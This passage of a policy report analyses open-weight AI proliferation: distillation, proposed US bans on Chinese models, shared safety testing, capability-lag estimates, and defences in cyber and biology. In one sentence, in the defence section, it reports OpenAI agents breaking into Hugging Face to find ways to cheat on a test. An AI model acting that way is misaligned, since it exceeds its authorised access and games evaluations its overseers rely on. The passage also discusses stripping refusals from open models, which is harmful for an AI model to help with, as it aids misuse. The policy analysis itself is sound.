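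American companies try to detect and block the accounts involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also share information about such attempts, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. If the blocking works, a Chinese developer has to produce more training data itself or find another source, which takes time.

Chan expects these measures to have an effect sooner than limits on computing power. Distillation mostly helps with post-training, the later stage in which a developer improves a model's performance on particular tasks, so blocking it can delay updates to existing models. A shortage of chips mainly affects pretraining, the long first stage that gives a new flagship model its basic abilities.

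There is some evidence that better safeguards against distillation delay new models. One of the unnamed people in The Business Times said these safeguards had partly held up GLM-5.5, and another said they had slowed Moonshot. But Moonshot has reportedly switched to distilling from Google's and Meta's models, so a company that blocks distillation may only send developers to a competitor unless all the leading companies are equally strict. Developers can also distil from open-weight models on their own machines, where nobody can block them.

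The US government could add penalties. In April 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a bill that would direct officials to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly distil American models, and to consider trade restrictions and financial sanctions against them. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and in the same week a White House official accused Moonshot of improperly accessing American models. Shepard and Eastland report that Beijing warned it would retaliate. Sanctions might deter distillation, but they could make it harder to persuade China to cooperate on testing.

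Many supporters of chip and distillation measures mainly want to keep American AI ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. A larger American lead would not necessarily mean fewer or weaker uncensored models. If American closed models improved faster while Chinese open-weight models improved at the same pace as before, the lead would grow, but people who modify open-weight models would have the same ones to work with.

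### Barring Chinese models from American use

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report with 12 recommendations on Chinese AI. They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on them. None of these proposals is law. Moolenaar had already co-sponsored a narrower bill on federal agencies in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*.

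The chairmen are worried about espionage and dependence. Their committees spent seven months investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. They did not establish that Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information at any of the three, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Safak. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines need not send data to China, so the remaining worry is that a model contains hidden flaws or harmful behaviour. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the report vague on this point and notes that any AI system might have hard-to-detect flaws. DoorDash told the committees that it treats the models' outputs as untrusted.

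The evidence that Americans depend on Chinese models is stronger. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens processed for American users through OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that run models on their own hardware, so they may understate how many companies use Chinese models.

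These measures would do very little to reduce misuse. Federal contract rules do not cover a fraudster who runs an uncensored Qwen model at home, and Amodei's point that attackers are rarely legitimate American businesses also applies here.

| Measure | Espionage | Dependence | Spread of uncensored models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in federal systems and contract work | Protects government data | Reduces it among contractors | Almost no effect |
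| Removal from critical infrastructure | Limits damage from hidden flaws | Reduces it in a few sectors | Almost no effect |
| List of the AI models inside a product | Helps find Chinese models | Helps measure it | Could reveal services that run altered models |
| American open-weight programme | Offers a domestic choice | Could reduce it most | Could give modifiers new base models |
| Limits on chips and distillation | Little effect | May weaken Chinese competitors | May delay new base models |

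A ban that also stopped American hubs from hosting Chinese models would affect misuse more, because casual users would find fewer uncensored versions. Determined users could still get them from ModelScope or another foreign hub. Such a ban might violate the First Amendment, Chan warned in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. The White House reportedly prefers to ban particular models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. But anyone who alters a banned model can rename the copy, so hubs would have to check model fingerprints to enforce even a selective ban.

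Bans can also hurt defenders. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, helped Hugging Face contain the break-in by OpenAI agents.

The chairmen also propose a national programme to develop American open-weight models. It would offer developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and legal access to leading American models for training, and federal agencies would provide steady demand. Hedlin supports American open-weight models for safety reasons and argues that the United States should make safer ones a national priority.

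Safer American models might attract honest companies away from Chinese ones, but someone looking for harmful help will choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. The programme could increase the supply of uncensored models if it paid for stronger base models that people can modify to remove refusals. The government could reduce this risk by funding only developers whose models pass a worst-case test.

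### Why China allows open releases

China can stop its companies from publishing weights whenever it wants, through the law or by other means. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) infers from this that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

The Chinese government has several reasons to allow open-weight releases. They bring Chinese technology into companies around the world, some of which may then buy Chinese cloud services. They also bring start-ups attention that helps them attract investors and staff. Cheap models push American companies to lower their prices, which may appeal to a government that resents American chip controls. *Two Loops* (2026), by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a feedback loop in which wide use helps developers improve their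 models and better models attract more users.

China's support for openness is qualified, though. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source, but also for AI to be secure and controllable. A central 2023 regulation on generative AI gives equal weight to development and security. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

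China's rules mainly cover AI services offered to the public inside the country. Companies providing these services must censor political content and monitor use. Developers also train some political restrictions into the weights before release. These rules give Beijing considerable control over what people in China can do with a model, but very little over someone abroad who downloads it and removes the restrictions.

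Some observers expect Beijing to restrict open releases once dissidents start using them. Webster doubts this, because the government already checks the identity of internet users and watches the platforms that reach large audiences. He thinks officials are more likely to act if cyberattacks using the models threaten Chinese interests. The debate would probably change quickly if someone used an uncensored Chinese model in a serious attack on a Chinese bank or power company.

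Commercial interests could also change, since a developer with enough chips to serve its customers, and enough paying customers, has less reason to give its best model away. Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to leading Chinese models by July 2026, according to Outlook India. If it applied such limits to weights, they could affect the strongest uncensored models more than any American measure. Modifiers would still have every Chinese model already published and new models from other countries, but Uren judges the American ones inferior.

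### What shared testing would require

Neither government can keep dangerous weights off the internet if the other allows their release, so both have a reason to agree on tests. Their interests overlap most in biology, since an engineered pandemic could spread in both countries. Cyber tests would be harder to agree on because both governments want strong cyber capabilities.

Testers would need a model's weights before publication to run a worst-case test. Access to a hosted version, which the British and American institutes used to test Kimi K3, would not be enough. A Chinese developer is unlikely to give unpublished weights to an American agency, and American developers would be just as reluctant to give theirs to China.

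Each government could instead test its own developers' models under a common procedure that specifies how much retraining to do, which tools to allow and which tests to run. Once a developer published the weights, the other government could repeat the procedure and compare scores. This check is much easier with open-weight models than with closed ones, whose weights stay private. A large difference in scores would suggest that the first test was careless or dishonest, but by then the model would already be public. The risk of being caught might still keep both governments reasonably honest.

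The tests themselves are sensitive. A cyber test that uses unknown software flaws would reveal those flaws to the other government. Testers could use flaws that companies have already fixed, but a model's training data may describe them, which would inflate its score. For biology, the two sides could share the general method and keep the most dangerous questions to themselves, but their scores would then be harder to compare.

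The governments would also have to agree beforehand on the score above which developers must keep a model's weights private. The United States has no such limit for its own developers, and its voluntary framework leaves out open-weight models. Tech Brew suggests that officials excluded them partly because users can remove the safeguards after a review. That is a good reason not to rely on tests of the original model, but it does not apply to tests of a copy with the safeguards already removed. It will be hard to persuade China to accept such tests until the United States requires them of its own developers.

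Other countries would eventually have to take part too. Mistral AI is French, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Qwen in June 2026. An agreement could begin with the few countries whose developers train leading models from scratch, since most other developers start from weights that those developers have published.

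## How much delay the measures buy and what it costs

Requiring every developer to hold back a model's weights for 90 days would delay uncensored copies by about three months. Making safeguards take a hundred times longer to remove would delay the copies by about six days. The 90-day hold would also postpone the benefits of open-weight models, so its value depends heavily on what defenders do with the extra time.

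### A sum for the delay

Four periods separate a closed model's new capability from an uncensored copy that people can easily run:

Total delay = capability lag + release delay + modification time + repackaging time

The capability lag ends when a developer would normally publish the weights of an equally capable model. The release delay is any extra wait that a rule imposes. After the release, a modifier removes the model's refusals and a repackager compresses the result.

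Suppose the lag is four months (122 days), modification takes the 90 minutes Weidmann claims for Gemma 4, and repackaging takes a day, which is a guess. The total is about 123 days, and modification is 0.05% of it.

| Change | Days added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 123 |
| Modification takes 100 times as long | 6 | 129 |
| Repackaging takes a week | 6 | 129 |
| All developers wait 30 days | 30 | 153 |
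| All developers wait 90 days | 90 | 213 |

Developers would have to make modification take about 1,440 times as long to gain 90 days by that means alone. This could happen if a model lacked dangerous knowledge and a modifier needed months to collect the missing material. Retraining would add little, since the run in *Deep Ignorance* took only 17 hours.

The last two rows apply only if every developer waits. Amazon released Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available since 4 November and scored higher on a broad index, so delaying Ergo alone by 90 days would not have changed the total.

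Voluntary delays have been short so far. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

### Measuring the capability lag

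The usual way to measure an open-weight model's lag is to count the days between the release of the first closed model to reach its score and the release of its own weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that combines many tests. The lag was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo.

The lag also grows between releases. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but the closed model it had matched was 93 days old.

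CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyber tasks it matched a closed model from February 2026, a lag of four months. The assessment estimates capability using item response theory, which infers the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model from which tasks each model solves. On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points stronger than another has ten times the odds of solving a task, which would raise a 50% chance of success to 91%.

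Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points since January on the research group Epoch AI's own index. Epoch estimates a longer lag on cyber tasks, at six to seven months for GLM-5.3 (Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared the length of the tasks that models complete half the time and estimated a lag of 4.4 months (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

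| Source | Date in 2026 | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, general and cyber | 6 months and 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's estimate | September | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
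| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Z.AI rated GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but on CAISI's unpublished software test it did worse than the older Opus 4.6.

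Easy tests also hide differences between models. GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview on one set of school mathematics problems, but on a test of attacks on browser code it scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging models from different periods by one fixed set of benchmarks.

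It is not clear whether the gap is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed in cyber tasks since 2025, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Epoch's general estimate rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. These estimates cover only abilities that open-weight models have already reached. AISI cautions that its figure does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in cyber ability that closed models made in April 2026.

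### What the sum leaves out

The four-month total is based on a compressed copy being easy to run, but the largest models still need a data centre. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models of up to a year earlier. For someone with a gaming computer, the total could therefore be closer to a year than to four months. Mozilla's figures also show this gap, with the best open-weight model that fits on one graphics card scoring 23 points below the top one.

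An altered model may also work less well than the original. Epoch's figures equate 8 points with about four months of progress, so if alteration and compression lowered a model's score by 4 points, the uncensored copy would perform like a model two months older. But the loss from alteration seems small. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 and found that it refused less but could still do most of its normal tasks.

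A lower price can partly make up for weaker performance. One run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek got less far on average, but an attacker could run it about 71 times for the price of one Opus run.

The sum also leaves out how many people use a model. Suppose 10,000 people a month start using an uncensored copy, beginning four months after the closed model's release. A year after that release, 80,000 people would have used the copy. A three-month delay would cut this to 50,000, and a hub rule that halved the number of new users would cut it to 40,000. After three years, the totals would be 320,000 with no measure, 290,000 with the delay and 160,000 with the hub rule. For fraud, limiting the number of users could therefore matter more than delay in the long run.

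### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep such capabilities from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and improving safeguards.

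Toner objects that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. The most advanced model at a given time may need a huge computing cluster, but within a couple of years a gaming computer can often do the same work. A government that wanted to block that ability forever would have to watch more people and more machines every year. She compares this to a world in which bomb-makers needed less and less uranium, until anyone with enough soil was a suspect. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that controls on nuclear weapons, though very costly, were somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

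Toner still supports limited delays to open releases, better forecasts of dangerous abilities and urgent work on defences while the buffer lasts. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments to treat adaptation as a complement to restrictions on AI capabilities.

A forecast can give officials more time to prepare without delaying any model. If they learn in January that a dangerous capability will probably reach closed models in April and open-weight ones in August, they have seven months to prepare, instead of the four they would have if they found out in April. But Toner accepts that this buffer may still be too short, especially if several threats arrive together or someone finds a way to make models that are already published much more capable.

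### Software: finding flaws and installing fixes

Cybersecurity offers the best test so far of whether defenders use a buffer. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes how the Firefox team fixed 271 flaws it found with an early version of the model. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws that April, about 14 times its average monthly rate over the previous 14 months, when it fixed about 420 in total (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*).

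Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August. In Anthropic's tests on flaws in Chrome's code, it built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 56. On this measure, Mythos Preview's lead lasted about four months, although Epoch's broader cyber index puts GLM-5.3 further behind. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its restricted release helped and that a rival's open release is dangerous, but Mozilla did make real fixes.

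A fix does not protect users until they install the update. Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can study a fix before users receive it. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This was a controlled test, but Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The software developer jyn concludes in *a year to fix security* that deploying fixes is now the hard part.

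Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. That precaution is weaker if a model can work out the flaw from the fix alone. Software companies could shorten the time between publishing a fix and sending it to users, which would help whatever happens to open-weight releases.

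Organisations that update slowly benefit most from a long buffer. Suppose a company takes 60 days to find and fix a set of flaws, and hospitals install updates once a year, with dates spread evenly over the year. After 123 days, 17% of hospitals would have the fixes. Six more days would raise this to 19%, and 90 more days to 42%. Most hospitals would still be exposed under a release rule that added three months of delay, so the government would also have to help them update faster.

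### Biology: slower defences

None of the lag estimates above measures the ability to help make a biological weapon, so they don't show how long the buffer in biology is. Toner, who stresses that she is not an expert, suggests defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring outbreaks, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens. A government might buy masks within a few months, but a universal flu vaccine could take many years, and three more months would make little difference to it.

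In this field, a rule that keeps the most dangerous weights private, or keeps dangerous knowledge out of them, is therefore more useful than one that only delays their release. Work on defences also has to start earlier. Toner argued that the buffer had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats.

The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that controls modelled on nuclear verification are no longer enough, because misuse on private computers goes unseen. DNA screening can catch a dangerous order whether or not the customer used AI, but it would miss someone who could make the material without ordering it.

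### What restriction costs

The industry letter of 24 July 2026 makes the general case against restriction. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft organised it and 235 companies signed, including NVIDIA, Amazon and later OpenAI. The signatories argue that closed models can also fail or be breached, that outsiders may not notice, and that one failure can affect everyone if they all depend on a few suppliers. They also argue that open weights let many researchers look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. The letter defends distillation as a normal way to improve models, but Anthropic's reply three days later called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

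The signatories, like Anthropic, have money at stake. NVIDIA sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Microsoft and Amazon host them. The letter's argument about dependence is strong against a ban but weaker against a test that most models would pass, because companies could still choose among many open-weight models.

**Competition.** Running a model about as good as GPT-4 cost roughly $20 per million tokens three years ago and now costs about $0.40, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, credits them with much of the price drop. Better chips and software probably contributed too.

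AISI's prices give an idea of what a delay could cost. On cyber tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. A security firm with 1,000 such tasks a month would pay about $27,000 more if it had to use Opus 4.6 for three months while waiting for GLM-5.2. It might pay less by using an older open-weight model. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also cited lower costs when it urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

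**Privacy and control.** Researchers in Lausanne worked with the Red Cross on an open medical model that follows its humanitarian guidelines, and are preparing clinical trials in Switzerland and Tanzania (Tech.eu, *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure*, 2026). An organisation that holds the weights can keep patient data in-house, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model halfway through a trial. A rule for every open-weight model would affect a project like this, though one for only the most capable models probably would not.

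Some safety research requires direct access to model weights. AISI does such research, though it also warns about the risks of publishing weights. Governments could arrange private access for selected laboratories, but students and small institutes would find it harder to take part.

**Defence.** In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for information that would help them cheat in a test. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 in its response because closed models had refused to help. It had begun containing the intrusion with open models by the time OpenAI's team got in touch, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by GRC.

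CAISI's tests may explain why GLM-5.2 was useful. The model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused the longer tasks that involved building attacks. Those tasks resemble some of the work of investigating an attack, but the lack of refusals also helps attackers.

Z.AI published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so under a 90-day rule Hugging Face's staff would not have had it in July. They might have managed with an older model. Companies with closed models could also reduce this problem by giving verified security teams access with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, if teams can get that access before they need it.

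Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated. He points out that a hospital cannot change its methods in a week the way a ransomware group can (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Hugging Face's experience only partly supports Delangue, because the company has skilled staff and its own servers, which many hospitals lack.

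### Legal protection in exchange for tested releases

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a way to get some of the benefits of openness while still testing models. Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, and American AI companies want Congress to protect them from it when they work together against security threats and distillation. The proposal would require any company that claimed this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

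The think tank argues that American open releases are now too irregular for businesses to plan around. With a schedule, defenders would also know roughly when to expect a new model, so the buffer would be easier to use. But a company that had promised a release by a certain date would have reason to want a lenient evaluator, so the government should choose the evaluator and let a failed test override the schedule.

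The proposal would not delay Chinese releases, and companies that didn't want the protection could ignore it. It could also give modifiers stronger base models, as could the House chairmen's programme for American open-weight models. The Manhattan Institute concedes that only a narrow range of models is both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. There seems to be some room, since the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one by Raschka's figures. An American model that closed the gap without exceeding the Chinese model's dangerous abilities would give businesses another choice while giving modifiers little they did not already have.
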